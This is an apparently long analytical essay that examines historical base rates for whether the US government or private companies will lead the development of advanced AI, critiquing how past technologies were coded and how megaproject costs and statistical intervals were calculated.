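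The reader's argument is good, but the example is poor. The US Navy paid for much of Rosenblatt's work in the late 1950s, so the answer for neural networks depends on which inventor the coder picks. The airplane code also doesn't really require anyone to look for the inventors of neural networks. The Wrights built the first airplane that worked, so their counterpart in AI is whoever builds the first AGI, while McCulloch and Pitts are closer to the people who worked out the theory of wings.

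The author's reply is weaker. Uncertainty about which stage will matter is a reason to code every case at every stage and see how much the answer changes. If the coder picks one stage for the airplane and another for nanotechnology, the total averages answers to different questions, using weights nobody chose. Errors would cancel only if the coder's choices favoured the government about as often as they favoured companies, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

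The outcomes defined in both studies are also a strong reason to code each past technology at its first working version. The IAPS forecast is about the first system to reach AIR-10, and the forum study's is about control just before the first successful AGI. Wartime production at Boeing therefore does not change the airplane's zero. The objection about the genome still holds, because the American government led much of the work on the first sequence.

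### Control over a technology's life

A code for one stage is weak evidence of who will control the technology ten or twenty years later. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that control changes in a fairly predictable way. Leung studies what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies, which could bring great economic value and substantially affect national security. She follows three actors, the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints.

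In Leung's model, a technology passes through three phases: emergence and promise, commercialisation and proliferation, then consolidation and contestation. She tests the model on three American cases. The phases begin in 1957, 1992 and 2001 for aerospace; 1953, 1980 and 2001 for biotechnology; and 1970, 1981 and 1991 for cryptography. The state and firms have reasons to cooperate because firms want a supportive environment for research and the state wants the technology they produce. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from transferring knowledge, skilled people and products to foreign adversaries.

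Leung dates AI's first phase from 1956 to 2012 and its commercial phase from 2013. She predicted that AI firms would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, that researchers would lose political influence, and that the state would use tools such as export controls more often. The United States has since restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits the prediction about defence. But these predictions are about restrictions and pressure, so all of them could come true without any AI project passing the IAPS test.

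Leung's dates also show how much the coding depends on when a technology is said to begin. If aerospace starts in 1957, the year of Sputnik, its first phase falls in the Cold War and the state is bound to look important. If it starts in 1903, its first developers are the Wright brothers, who ran a private bicycle business. Leung has a good reason for her date, since she is interested in technologies that great powers compete over, but anyone who used her cases to calculate a base rate would also be adopting that choice.

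In his history of computers and chips, Mowery finds that federal research money and purchases had the most influence in the early years, when defence was the main customer, and that the government's influence shrank as commercial sales grew. In 1980 the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast chips for military use. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Mowery says the programme failed to meet its objectives. Slomovic, writing before it ended, reported that it had met its early technical targets, but that firms such as Intel had stayed out because they feared security rules would limit their commercial sales.

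The two accounts are compatible because one describes the state's power as a buyer and the other its power to restrict. A state that buys every chip can shape the product, but it loses that power when other customers arrive. It can still forbid exports or classify research, and it has more reason to once rivals want the technology. The state may never have been the main buyer of AI, since consumers and businesses were paying for large models almost from the start. If so, it can restrict AI companies but has less influence over their products than it had over Fairchild's in 1962.

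### Credit for the inputs

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has made the best-known case for crediting governments with major innovations. In *The Entrepreneurial State* she argues that the state makes the boldest early investments, which private firms avoid because they cost too much and may fail. Her favourite example is the iPhone. She and her co-authors wrote that public money directly funded every technology that makes it "smart", including the internet, GPS, touch screens, and the voice assistant Siri.

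In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply to Mariana Mazzucato that she commits a "supply-chain fallacy" by treating everything that came before an invention as necessary to it. They compare this to crediting the inventor of the piano with a concerto. Governments now fund so much that almost any invention has a public grant somewhere in its past, and McCloskey and Mingardi ask what private firms would have done if the government had not acted.

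Yerger (2024), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State-Guided Innovation*, tests the argument on two parts of the iPhone. He shares the critics' general view, but his two cases lead to different conclusions. E. A. Johnson built a finger-operated touch screen at a British defence laboratory in the 1960s, and later advances came from the University of Kentucky and Bell Laboratories. The iPhone's gestures originated in Wayne Westerman's doctoral research at the University of Delaware, which received some government grants. Westerman and his professor founded a company, which Apple bought in 2005. Yerger finds no public mission behind any of this work and credits the entrepreneurs.

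He credits the state with GPS. In 1957 two physicists at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory worked out Sputnik's orbit from its radio signal. A colleague working for the Navy realized that the method could be reversed to work out a submarine's position from a satellite's signal. The Navy had a working satellite system by 1964. The Defense Department started GPS in 1973 and completed its set of 24 satellites two decades later. The government needed the system, directed its development and still runs it.

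Mazzucato's critics are right that funding an input is not the same as leading a project. If Westerman's grants were enough to make the touch screen government-led, almost every technology would be, and the coding could not distinguish the touch screen from GPS. But the critics' own test, whether a private firm would eventually have built the technology, doesn't work as a coding rule either. It helps judge whether public money was well spent, but the Defense Department led GPS whatever the answer. Slomovic considers whether a chip industry would have grown up without the government, perhaps a few years later, and concludes that the question loses its meaning because military and commercial demand probably drove each other.

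The same distinction settles an argument about the internet. ARPA built ARPANET deliberately, for a purpose of its own, but nobody there had planned the commercial internet. McCloskey and Mingardi say that the internet was an unintended by-product of military research, which is fair of the commercial internet but not of ARPANET. They also say that the Defense Department ended the Air Force's work on a decentralised communications network.

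### Making the codes more reliable

A coder should write down the stage before looking up who led it, and describe it precisely enough that someone else would find the same event. "The first working version" is too vague, because it could mean the Wrights' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds, or their 1905 airplane, which could stay up for more than half an hour. AIR-10 has a demanding performance threshold, so its counterpart is an early version that did something useful rather than the first that worked at all.

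A nearby threshold would not change the code for the airplane or the American computer, but the genome's code is more sensitive to the choice. The Wrights built the qualifying airplane under either threshold. Moving from ENIAC to SEAC replaces a university project under an Army contract with a government laboratory's own project, but both are government-led.

Partial codes help with the genome. If the public project and Celera each get half the credit for the 2000 draft, and American agencies get two-thirds of the public half because the Sanger Centre did about a third of that work, the American government's share is ½ × ⅔, or about 33%. That is below the forum study's threshold of half. For the complete sequence of 2003, the share is 67%, which is above it. Both figures are somewhat too high because other countries also did some of the work, and shares of the sequence are only a rough stand-in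 for shares of the decisions. Still, the figures show how the reader and the study could reach opposite codes from the same facts.

The forum study's author suggested going further, by scoring government control at each stage and weighting the stages by how much they might matter for AGI. Suppose a coder scores the computer 0.3 for the science, 1 for the first working version and 0.2 for large-scale use, and gives these stages weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The combined score is

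(0.2 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.70.

These numbers are invented, and real weights would also be a matter of judgement. But a reader who disagreed with the weights could change them, which isn't possible when the coder has picked one stage for each case without saying so.

None of this shows whether another person would assign the same codes. To find out, one researcher can write a short history of each case, stating who paid, who could stop the work and who received the result. At least two others then apply the written rule separately, preferably without knowing what answer the study's authors expect. They should record how often they agree before discussing their differences, because discussion will remove most of the disagreement without making the rule clearer.

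The raw rate of agreement can flatter the coders, since two people who guess will often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each coder says "government-led". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

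Suppose two people code 35 technologies. They agree that 10 are government-led and 18 are private, and they disagree about 7. Their rate of agreement is 28/35, or 80%. If one of them called 14 cases government-led and the other 13, chance alone would give

*p*ₑ = (14/35 × 13/35) + (21/35 × 22/35) ≈ 0.53,

so kappa is about 0.58. Researchers often call that "moderate", which sounds worse than 80% and is probably a fairer description. The seven disputed cases are also worth publishing by name. If most of them turn out to be like the genome, with different leaders at different stages, the coders need a better rule about stages more than they need further research into the history.

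Because Anderson-Samways worked on the codes for both, agreement between the forum study and the IAPS report can't take the place of this check.

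## Megaprojects and the cost of development

In the IAPS data, the government led 78% of megaprojects, a higher share than in any other class. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the usual explanation, that the government has more money than any single private actor. If AIR-10 turns out to be very expensive, a government project is likely, provided that cost was why governments led the earlier megaprojects and that companies still can't raise as much money as a state.

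### What the 78% counts

Brian Potter's *The US Megaprojects Database*, published in Construction Physics, includes both construction and technology projects. Among them are the Apollo programme, the Empire State Building, the transcontinental railroad, bridges, football stadiums, space telescopes, bombers and a Vanderbilt country house. Volunteers added some of the entries, and the cost figures don't all cover the same things. The two estimates for the F/A-18 fighter, for example, are $5 billion and about $2 billion.

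To pass the IAPS filter of 0.1% of US GDP, a project running today would have to cost about $32 billion a year, assuming a 2026 GDP of about $32 trillion. The construction industry usually calls anything over $1 billion in total a megaproject. By that looser definition, ConstructConnect's *Megaprojects Continuing to Add Market Share* counts $217.7 billion of American megaprojects that broke ground in the year to January 2026. Commercial developments, led by data centres, made up $84 billion of this. Hardly any of these projects would pass the IAPS filter.

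The table applies the filter to some of the best-known projects by spreading each project's cost evenly over its years and dividing by GDP. These calculations are rough and do not come from the IAPS dataset.

| Project | Cost at the time | Average share of GDP | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber, 1938–42 | $3 billion | 0.5% | The Army, with Boeing as contractor |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2 billion | 0.2% | The Army |
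| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | 0.2% | NASA |
| SAGE air-defence computers, 1951–63 | $10 billion | 0.2% | The Air Force |
| Boeing 747, 1967–70 | $0.8 billion | 0.02% | Boeing |
| Boeing 787, 2002–12 | $16.3 billion | 0.01% | Boeing |
| SpaceX Starship, 2019–23 | $7.5 billion | 0.006% | SpaceX |

The database has more than 60 aerospace entries, but only the B-29, SAGE and Apollo exceed 0.1% by this method. Boeing's 747, a famous gamble, would have had to cost five times as much to qualify. The filter therefore removes nearly every private technology that could serve as a comparison. The technologies that remain all date from the Second World War or the Cold War, so a forecaster can't tell whether the government led them because they were expensive or because it feared an enemy.

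The result also depends on how a project's cost is spread over time. Comparing total cost with a single year's GDP would classify the Space Shuttle and the Polaris missile as megaprojects and put the Boeing 787 almost exactly at the threshold. This method would include so many weapons that it probably wasn't used to produce a list of about nine megaprojects.

The percentage suggests that the government led seven of nine megaprojects, which would leave only two private ones. At least two private American projects, both construction projects, are large enough to qualify. The Union Pacific and Central Pacific companies built the transcontinental railroad in the 1860s for roughly $100 million, or about 0.2% of GDP a year, with federal loans and land grants. A group of oil companies built the Trans-Alaska Pipeline between 1975 and 1977 for about $8 billion, or 0.14% of GDP a year.

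Highways, dams and pipelines probably don't belong in a forecast about who develops a technology. When Congress funded the Interstate Highway System in 1956, engineers already knew how to build a road, so there was no risk that a first version wouldn't work. The system was expensive because it was long. Governments lead road building mostly because charging every driver is hard and somebody has to force landowners to sell. They built large dams partly for flood control, which protects people whether or not they pay. These reasons for government involvement don't apply to an AI system.

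The Panama Canal is even stronger evidence against the idea that only states can pay for megaprojects. French investors put nearly $300 million into a private canal company and lost it when the company collapsed in 1889. The United States later finished the canal for about $375 million, so private investors had been willing to put up a comparable sum. Tolls have funded the canal's operations from the beginning, according to NYU Stern's *Big Builds*.

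The infrastructure entries are still a reasonable comparison for part of an AI project. Much of the money goes on data centres and power supplies, which companies know how to build and whose cost rises with their size, much as a highway's does. But companies are the ones building this infrastructure for AI.

### What the bomb and the Moon landings cost

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year and less in other years. Writers often cite the 0.4% figure without saying that it applies only to the peak year. Chessen and Martell, for example, give it as the annual figure, which is roughly double the actual average.

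| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the time | about $2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Average per year, in 2008 dollars | $4.4 billion | $7 billion |
| Average share of GDP | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The yearly averages and peak shares come from Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*, which reports the findings of the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The average shares are calculated from the totals. Averaging the bomb's cost over only 1943 to 1945, when the Army spent nearly all the money, gives a share of about 0.3%. NASA's total spending peaked at around 0.8%, but that includes much besides Apollo.

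Estimates of Apollo's cost depend on what is included and, even more, on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts direct research and development at $20.6 billion, or $25.8 billion with facilities, operations and the tracking network. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* uses consumer prices to convert the $25.8 billion to about $189 billion in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society (2019), a space advocacy group, got $264 billion in 2019 dollars from Dreier's data. Dreier's conversions rely mainly on an index of NASA's own costs, which have risen faster than consumer prices.

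Shares of GDP avoid this problem, and they are the better measure for forecasting because they show how large an effort the country was willing to make. At the same share of GDP, a peak year of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would now cost about $128 billion, and an average year about $64 billion.

### A limit that private companies passed

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when a crash programme could achieve AGI. They argued that money can't buy a breakthrough until researchers have divided the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. For example, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They thought that once there was a clear route to AGI, a state might spend on the scale of the bomb or Apollo, which they put at $80 billion a year.

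They loosely defined such an effort as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects, and judged that it would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Only a few of the richest states could afford it. This judgement was sensible in 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year and the computing for GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had cost about $12 million. Only five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion.

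Six years later, the judgement looks wrong, at least in dollars. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. That is about 2.3% of US GDP, between five and six times the peak share of the Manhattan Project. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion, which is about 0.7% of GDP.

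These figures overstate what companies spend on developing AI. Amazon's budget also covers warehouses, all four companies build abroad, and many of their computers run ordinary cloud services or existing AI models for customers instead of training new ones. The total also combines the spending of rival companies on separate efforts. And a data centre lasts for years and can train many models, so its full cost shouldn't be assigned to any one of them.

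Even with these caveats, private companies can pay for a project as large, relative to the American economy, as the Manhattan Project at its height. Matching that peak year would take $128 billion, which is 18% of the four companies' combined $725 billion. But it is also about 70% of their average budget, and it is unlikely that any of them already spends so much on one system.

Levin and Maas wrote that Silicon Valley would probably invest far more if a laboratory could make a convincing case that AGI was near, and they took the lack of such spending as evidence that it was not. They mistakenly treated the amount companies could afford as fixed, when it depends on what investors expect to earn.

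*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates what the US government could achieve by spending 0.8% of GDP a year, NASA's peak share, on AI for three years. The money would buy enough computing by the end of 2027 to train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, around two years ahead of the existing trend. But the paper also finds that this sum, $244 billion a year, is in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips.

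On these figures, the government would contribute mainly by putting everyone's computers under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even without extra money. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put the project first in line for power equipment. A company can't do either, however rich it is, because both rely on legal authority.

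### Railways and telephone cables

Private investors have paid for larger build-outs than this one. During the British railway mania, spending on new lines reached around 7% of GDP in 1847. The same share of the American economy today would be more than $2 trillion a year. Parliament had to approve each line, but shareholders paid for nearly all of them. American telecommunications companies spent more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996. Their investment peaked at a little over 1% of GDP in 2000, well above Apollo's share in any year.

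Neither boom appears as a single entry on a list of megaprojects, because hundreds of companies built separate lines and networks. If a coder added American railways and the telecommunications network to the IAPS class as two private megaprojects, the government's share would fall from seven of nine to seven of eleven, or 64%. If the coder instead kept only the new technologies in the table above that pass the filter, the share would rise to four of four. Adding railways and telecommunications is questionable because it treats an industry as a single project, but comparing $725 billion of spending by four companies with the Manhattan Project does the same.

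The railway and telecommunications investors also took a smaller technical risk than the builders of the atomic bomb. Trains had been running between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, and telephone companies had used optical fibre for years before the boom of the 1990s, so most of the money went into expanding technology that already worked. AI companies' technical risk is somewhere between the two. They don't know whether their spending will produce anything like AIR-10, but they can sell the models they make along the way, and those sales help persuade investors to fund the next models.

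### What cost predicts now

American scientific and industrial history suggests that cost alone is a poor guide to whether government or private companies will lead a project. Levin and Maas list several relatively inexpensive projects that still relied on public money. The LIGO observatory, which detects gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year over 19 years. Many companies could have afforded it, but none funded it, presumably because detecting gravitational waves would have given them nothing to sell.

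A simple model shows how cost and revenue work together. Let *C* be the cost of a project, *p* its chance of success, *R* the revenue that success would bring, and *S* the extra value that the state puts on security or prestige. A company that can raise the money goes ahead if *pR* > *C*. The state has a reason to go ahead if *p*(*R* + *S*) > *C*. Only the state will pay when

*pR* < *C* < *p*(*R* + *S*).

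Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 50% chance of success, and the state values success at $300 billion on top of any revenue. If success would bring in $20 billion of revenue, a company can expect only $10 billion and does not invest. The state can expect $160 billion of benefit, so it funds the project. If success would bring in $400 billion of revenue, a company can expect $200 billion and builds the project itself. In this hypothetical example, the state leads in the first case and the company in the second, although the cost is the same.

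American energy research in the 1970s suggests that public spending on this scale does not guarantee success. After the oil shock, the government spent almost $3.4 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, more than three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's annual average, but Live Science calls the results relatively ineffective. Its article *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* describes a paper by American and British researchers, who point out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single customer, the government, while new energy technology has to win over millions of households and firms.

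The government could still become involved if the next step were expensive enough. Suppose the largest private AI project costs $50 billion a year, another invented figure. A project ten times as large would cost about 1.6% of GDP, less than the four companies' combined spending. A project a hundred times as large would cost about 16%. No group of investors would supply that much, and Congress would probably approve it only in a major war. Levin and Maas's limit may therefore hold at the upper end of their range, where the cost would be a serious obstacle for the government too.

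A loss of investor confidence before anyone reached AIR-10 could also affect whether a government or a company gets there. The railway and telecommunications booms both ended in crashes. After the telecommunications crash, other companies bought the bankrupt firms' cables cheaply, and the state took over almost nothing. A crash would make chips and engineers cheaper, but this would help a government project mainly if officials already wanted one.

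For now, high cost may make a government project less likely. One IAPS participant doubted that the government would be willing to spend enough to compete with the leading companies, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney call budgets "double-edged" for this reason. Congress may refuse to spend that much in ordinary times but agree to after a national security shock. A forecaster who cites the 78% to raise the probability of government development because AIR-10 will be expensive should at least consider whether the expense lowers it.

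Another participant pointed out that a consortium might need coordination but no public money. The US government could take authority over the companies' training runs and receive a copy of the resulting model while the companies' shareholders kept paying. The project would pass the IAPS test, and a forecaster could not tell from its cost who was in charge.

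## Turning coded cases into a probability

Once every case has a code, the base rate is simple to calculate. The forum study's codes for 27.5 innovations add up to 7.7, so the rate of US government control is

7.7 / 27.5 = 0.28, or 28%.

Most of the codes are 0 or 1. The laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) count as 0, and the first synthetic virus (2002) counts as 1. The digital computer, which the study dates to 1943, gets 0.33. The author calls 28% a "naive" estimate of the chance that the US government will control the first AGI, assuming somebody builds one.

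### How precise the rate is

With so few cases, a rate of 28% could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of cases. Here it is about 8.6 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 11% to 45%.

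That interval is unreliable for small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the share of such intervals that contain the true rate varies erratically and that the textbook advice on when to trust them is defective. For small samples they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

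with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the forum study this comes to

(0.28 + 0.07 ± 0.18) / 1.14,

or about 15% to 47%. The data are therefore compatible with a government that controls one important innovation in seven and with one that controls nearly half of them.

An interval this wide is normal for a sample of this size. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a 90% interval of 7% to 40% for the share of defective items, based on a sample of 20. A factory could narrow that interval by inspecting another 200 items, but a forecaster who wants more strategic technologies has to relax the rule for including them.

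The Wilson interval is only approximate here. The formula assumes that every code is 0 or 1, and partial codes vary less than that, which makes the interval slightly too wide. A more important problem is that the formula treats the cases as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Several of the government's successes came out of the same war, and one decision to mobilise scientists may explain more than one of them. If the 27.5 cases carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval grows to about 12% to 53%. The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the codes or bias in the list.

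The textbook interval is misleading when a class has no government cases. None of the 35 IAPS cases is a nationalisation, so the observed rate is 0% and the interval has no width, as if nationalisation were impossible. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 10%. For a single number, a forecaster can use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived by treating every possible rate as equally likely beforehand. It replaces *k*/*n* with (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives 1/37, or about 3%, for nationalisation. The rule would raise the forum study's 28% only to about 29%, because the correction shrinks as the number of cases grows.

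### Changing a few codes

Each whole case in the forum study is worth 1/27.5, or 3.6 percentage points. The reader who objected to the codes for the airplane and the human genome wanted both to count as government-controlled. That would raise the total to 9.7 and the rate to

9.7 / 27.5 = 35%,

with a Wilson interval of about 20% to 54%. The reader's objection thus moves the estimate by seven points, well inside the original interval. Someone who accepts it only for the genome, which is the stronger of the two complaints, gets 8.7/27.5, or 32%.

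Changing other codes could lower the rate. A team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made the synthetic virus, a copy of poliovirus, with money from the Defense Department's research agency, and published the result. If paying for research isn't enough to make a project government-led, this case should probably be 0, and the rate falls to 6.7/27.5, or 24%. Changing only the codes that look too low will always raise the rate, so a fair recoding test has to look for mistakes in both directions. Recoding both the virus and the genome brings the total back to 7.7.

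These tests suggest that the overall rate is fairly robust. A forecaster would have to recode six cases from private to government, and none the other way, to bring the rate to 50%. The rates for smaller groups of cases are much more fragile.

### War and cost

The forum study splits its list of innovations in two ways to see whether the government controls more of them under particular conditions. The first split separates the two World Wars and the Cold War from all other years. The study leaves out the Spanish-American War, the Gulf War, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan because they threatened the United States less. American defence spending peaked at under 5% of GDP in each of those wars, compared with 13% in the Korean War, 14% in the First World War and 37.5% in the Second.

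The second split is by cost. An innovation counts as expensive if the organisation that completed it spent a share of that year's GDP that would be worth at least $1 billion today. This is about a thirtieth of the IAPS threshold for megaprojects, so the two studies' figures for expensive projects aren't comparable.

For the difference between two rates, the standard error is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

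The table gives the study's counts and rates, with the differences, standard errors and intervals calculated from them.

| Split | First group | Second group | Difference | Standard error | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and cold war / peace | 5.37 of 15.5 (35%) | 2.33 of 12 (19%) | 15 points | 17 points | 1.8 (0.5 to 6.8) |
| High cost / lower cost | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4.7 of 19.5 (24%) | 13 points | 20 points | 1.6 (0.5 to 5.1) |

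Both differences are smaller than their standard errors, so gaps of this size would often turn up even if war and cost made no difference. The author writes that government control "may be 1.8x more common" in war and 1.6 times more common for expensive projects. These figures describe the list accurately, and the author warned about the small samples. But the same data are compatible with war making government control seven times as common or half as common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 35% and 19%, a researcher would need about 130 technologies in each group, more than nine times as many as the study has.

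The war result also depends heavily on the disputed codes. The airplane (1903) and the genome (2000 or 2003) are both peacetime cases. If both count as government-controlled, the peacetime rate rises to 4.33/12, or 36%, slightly above the wartime rate, and the effect of war disappears. Recoding the genome alone cuts the ratio of the wartime rate to the peacetime rate from 1.8 to about 1.2. If only the synthetic virus, also a peacetime case, is recoded as private, the ratio rises to 3.1.

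The ratio also depends on the cost threshold. ARPANET, at about $675 million in today's dollars, is the only case near the $1 billion threshold. If the study gave it a full point for government control, lowering the threshold to $500 million would change the rates to 4/9 and 3.7/18.5 and raise their ratio from 1.6 to 2.2.

Even a large and certain difference between wartime and peacetime would have more than one possible explanation. The author points out that the split mostly separates the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War from the years before and after. That period also differed in other ways, including the growth of the federal government and of organised research. The author still thinks war is the best explanation, because many of the government's wartime innovations had an explicit military purpose. This view is reasonable, but it comes from the histories of the individual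 projects, and the counts add little support for it.

The study's 22% estimate of contractors' share of government-controlled innovations is even less certain because it is based on fewer than eight cases. Its Wilson interval is about 6% to 57%.

### Testing for a decline

People who doubt that the atomic bomb and Apollo are good precedents often say that the government has since lost its leading role. Leung made a version of this argument in her 2019 thesis. She wrote that the five largest American defence contractors together spent less than half as much on research as Microsoft or Google did alone, and that control over strategic technologies had moved away from the state. If she is right, a base rate drawn from cases going back to 1886 will be too high for a forecast made now.

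To look for a decline, the forum study ordered the innovations by date, grouped them in threes, and plotted the government's share of each group. The share peaked around 1945 but did not clearly fall over the whole period. However, the test could easily have missed a moderate decline, because with an average rate of 28%, the share in a group of three has a standard error of about 26 points. Comparing the earlier half of the list with the later half would be more sensitive, but the share would still have to drop by about 34 points, for example from 45% to 11%, before the difference reached two standard errors.

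The author then tried an indirect test. The share of the world's innovations that the US government controls is roughly the share developed by Americans multiplied by the fraction of American innovations that the government controls. If the United States now does a smaller share of the world's research, the share of innovations developed by Americans has probably fallen. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service reported that the American share of global spending on research and development had dropped from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020. The author traced the 69% to a chart in a 1997 Commerce Department report and found that the chart covered only the G7 countries, which excludes the Soviet Union.

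The author's estimates compare research spending in seven of the ten largest economies in each period, with the Soviet Union in the earlier group and China in the later one. The American share fell from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. Because the figures fluctuate and the data have gaps, the author concludes only that the share declined mildly, by perhaps 5 to 10 percentage points. Research spending is also a loose proxy for important inventions, since it includes the development of skincare products and ice cream flavours.

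This test leaves out the second factor, the government's share of American innovation, which matters more for the dispute between Leung and the people who cite Apollo. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s and only about a fifth by 2020. Funding research isn't the same as leading it, and the total now includes much commercial product development. Still, this decline is much steeper than the one the author measured, so "no clear decline" is a poor reason to pool the whole period since 1886.

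### The study's adjusted rates

The author used the wartime and peacetime rates to calculate what the base rate would be in two imagined futures. Both use a 2024 Metaculus forecast that gave a 56% chance of AGI within ten years, leaving 44% for later. In the peaceful scenario, the next ten years are all peaceful, and so are 80% of the years after that:

0.56 × 19% + 0.44 × (0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 35%) ≈ 20%.

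In the second scenario, the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 70% of later years are peaceful:

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%) ≈ 30%.

Ten years of cold war would raise the rate only from 28% to 30%, because the original rate already describes a fairly warlike century. War and cold war account for 15.5 of the 27.5 cases, or 56%. Peace would have a larger effect, lowering the rate by eight points. If AGI were certain to arrive during the cold war, the second calculation would give 35%.

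The author did not know whether the final push to AGI would be expensive, but suggested giving expensive cases somewhat more weight because AI research is costly now. Counting each of them three times gives

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%.

The choice of three is a judgement, and the author says so. The larger denominator can also mislead, because counting a case three times doesn't supply any new history. Someone who put *n* = 43.5 into the Wilson formula would get an interval of 20% to 46%, narrower than the original. The correct sample size for weighted cases is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

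43.5² / (8 × 3² + 19.5 × 1²) ≈ 21.

With 21 cases, the interval is about 16% to 53%. Giving more weight to the more relevant cases may reduce bias, but it also makes the estimate less precise.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply 28% by both 1.8 for a cold war and 1.6 for high cost. The result, 81%, is wrong because the ratios compare war with peace and expensive projects with cheap ones, whereas 28% is already an average over all of them. The two ratios also partly measure the same thing, since some projects, such as the atomic bomb, were both wartime and expensive.

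### The IAPS regression

Anderson-Samways and Delaney faced the opposite problem. They had five class rates and needed a way to combine them. The simplest is to average them, which gives

(40 + 63 + 57 + 78 + 23) / 5 ≈ 52%.

They instead gave the workshop participants an interactive tool based on a linear regression, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a government-led project. The user weights each class by how relevant it seems to AIR-10, and the tool returns a probability and an interval. Setting every weight to 1, which treats all five classes as equally informative, gives a probability of 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

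An invented example with two features shows why a regression and an average can disagree. Suppose the government led 80% of technologies that were expensive but had few commercial uses, 40% of those that were cheap but had many, and 50% of those that were neither expensive nor commercially broad. The regression takes 50% as its baseline. High cost then adds 30 points and commercial breadth subtracts 10, so it predicts

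50 + 30 − 10 = 70%

for a technology that has both features. The average of 80% and 40% is only 60%. The average treats the two rates as rival estimates of the same quantity and splits the difference, while the regression treats them as evidence about two separate effects and adds the effects together.

The regression's prediction depends on the baseline, which is the share of technologies with neither feature that the government led. If the baseline were 60%, high cost would add 20 points and breadth would subtract 20, so the prediction would be 60%. If the baseline were 30%, the prediction would be 90%. With two features, the prediction is the sum of the two class rates minus the baseline. With five, it is the sum of the five rates minus four times the baseline, as long as few cases belong to more than one class.

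The five IAPS rates add up to 261%. If the tool uses this ordinary additive form, its 59% implies a baseline of about 50.5%, since 261 − 4 × 50.5 = 59. A baseline of 45% would give 81%, and 55% would give 41%. At a baseline of 52%, the regression would match the average of the five rates. A difference of less than two points in the baseline could therefore explain the seven-point gap between the two methods, so there is little reason to regard 59% as an improvement on 52%.

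The IAPS data also contain very little information about the baseline. Every case is in the dataset because it belongs to at least one of the five classes, so there are no technologies with none of the features. If each case belonged to exactly one class, the baseline would be impossible to estimate, because the five effects could adjust to make any value fit equally well. The estimate therefore depends on the cases that belong to more than one class. The smallest class counts that match the published rates add up to seven more than the number of innovations. If those counts are right, at most seven technologies determine the baseline, which largely determines the final probability.

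The regression estimates six numbers, five effects and a baseline, from 35 cases, which is fewer than six cases for each number. Features that tend to occur together make this worse. To separate the effect of cost from the effect of ambition, the regression needs some projects that were expensive but routine and others that were ambitious but cheap. The additive form also assumes that high cost has the same effect on an AI system as on a dam. No past case has all five features, so the data can't test that assumption for a technology that does. The tool's very wide interval reflects some of these problems, but not the last one, because the interval calculation assumes that the additive form is correct.

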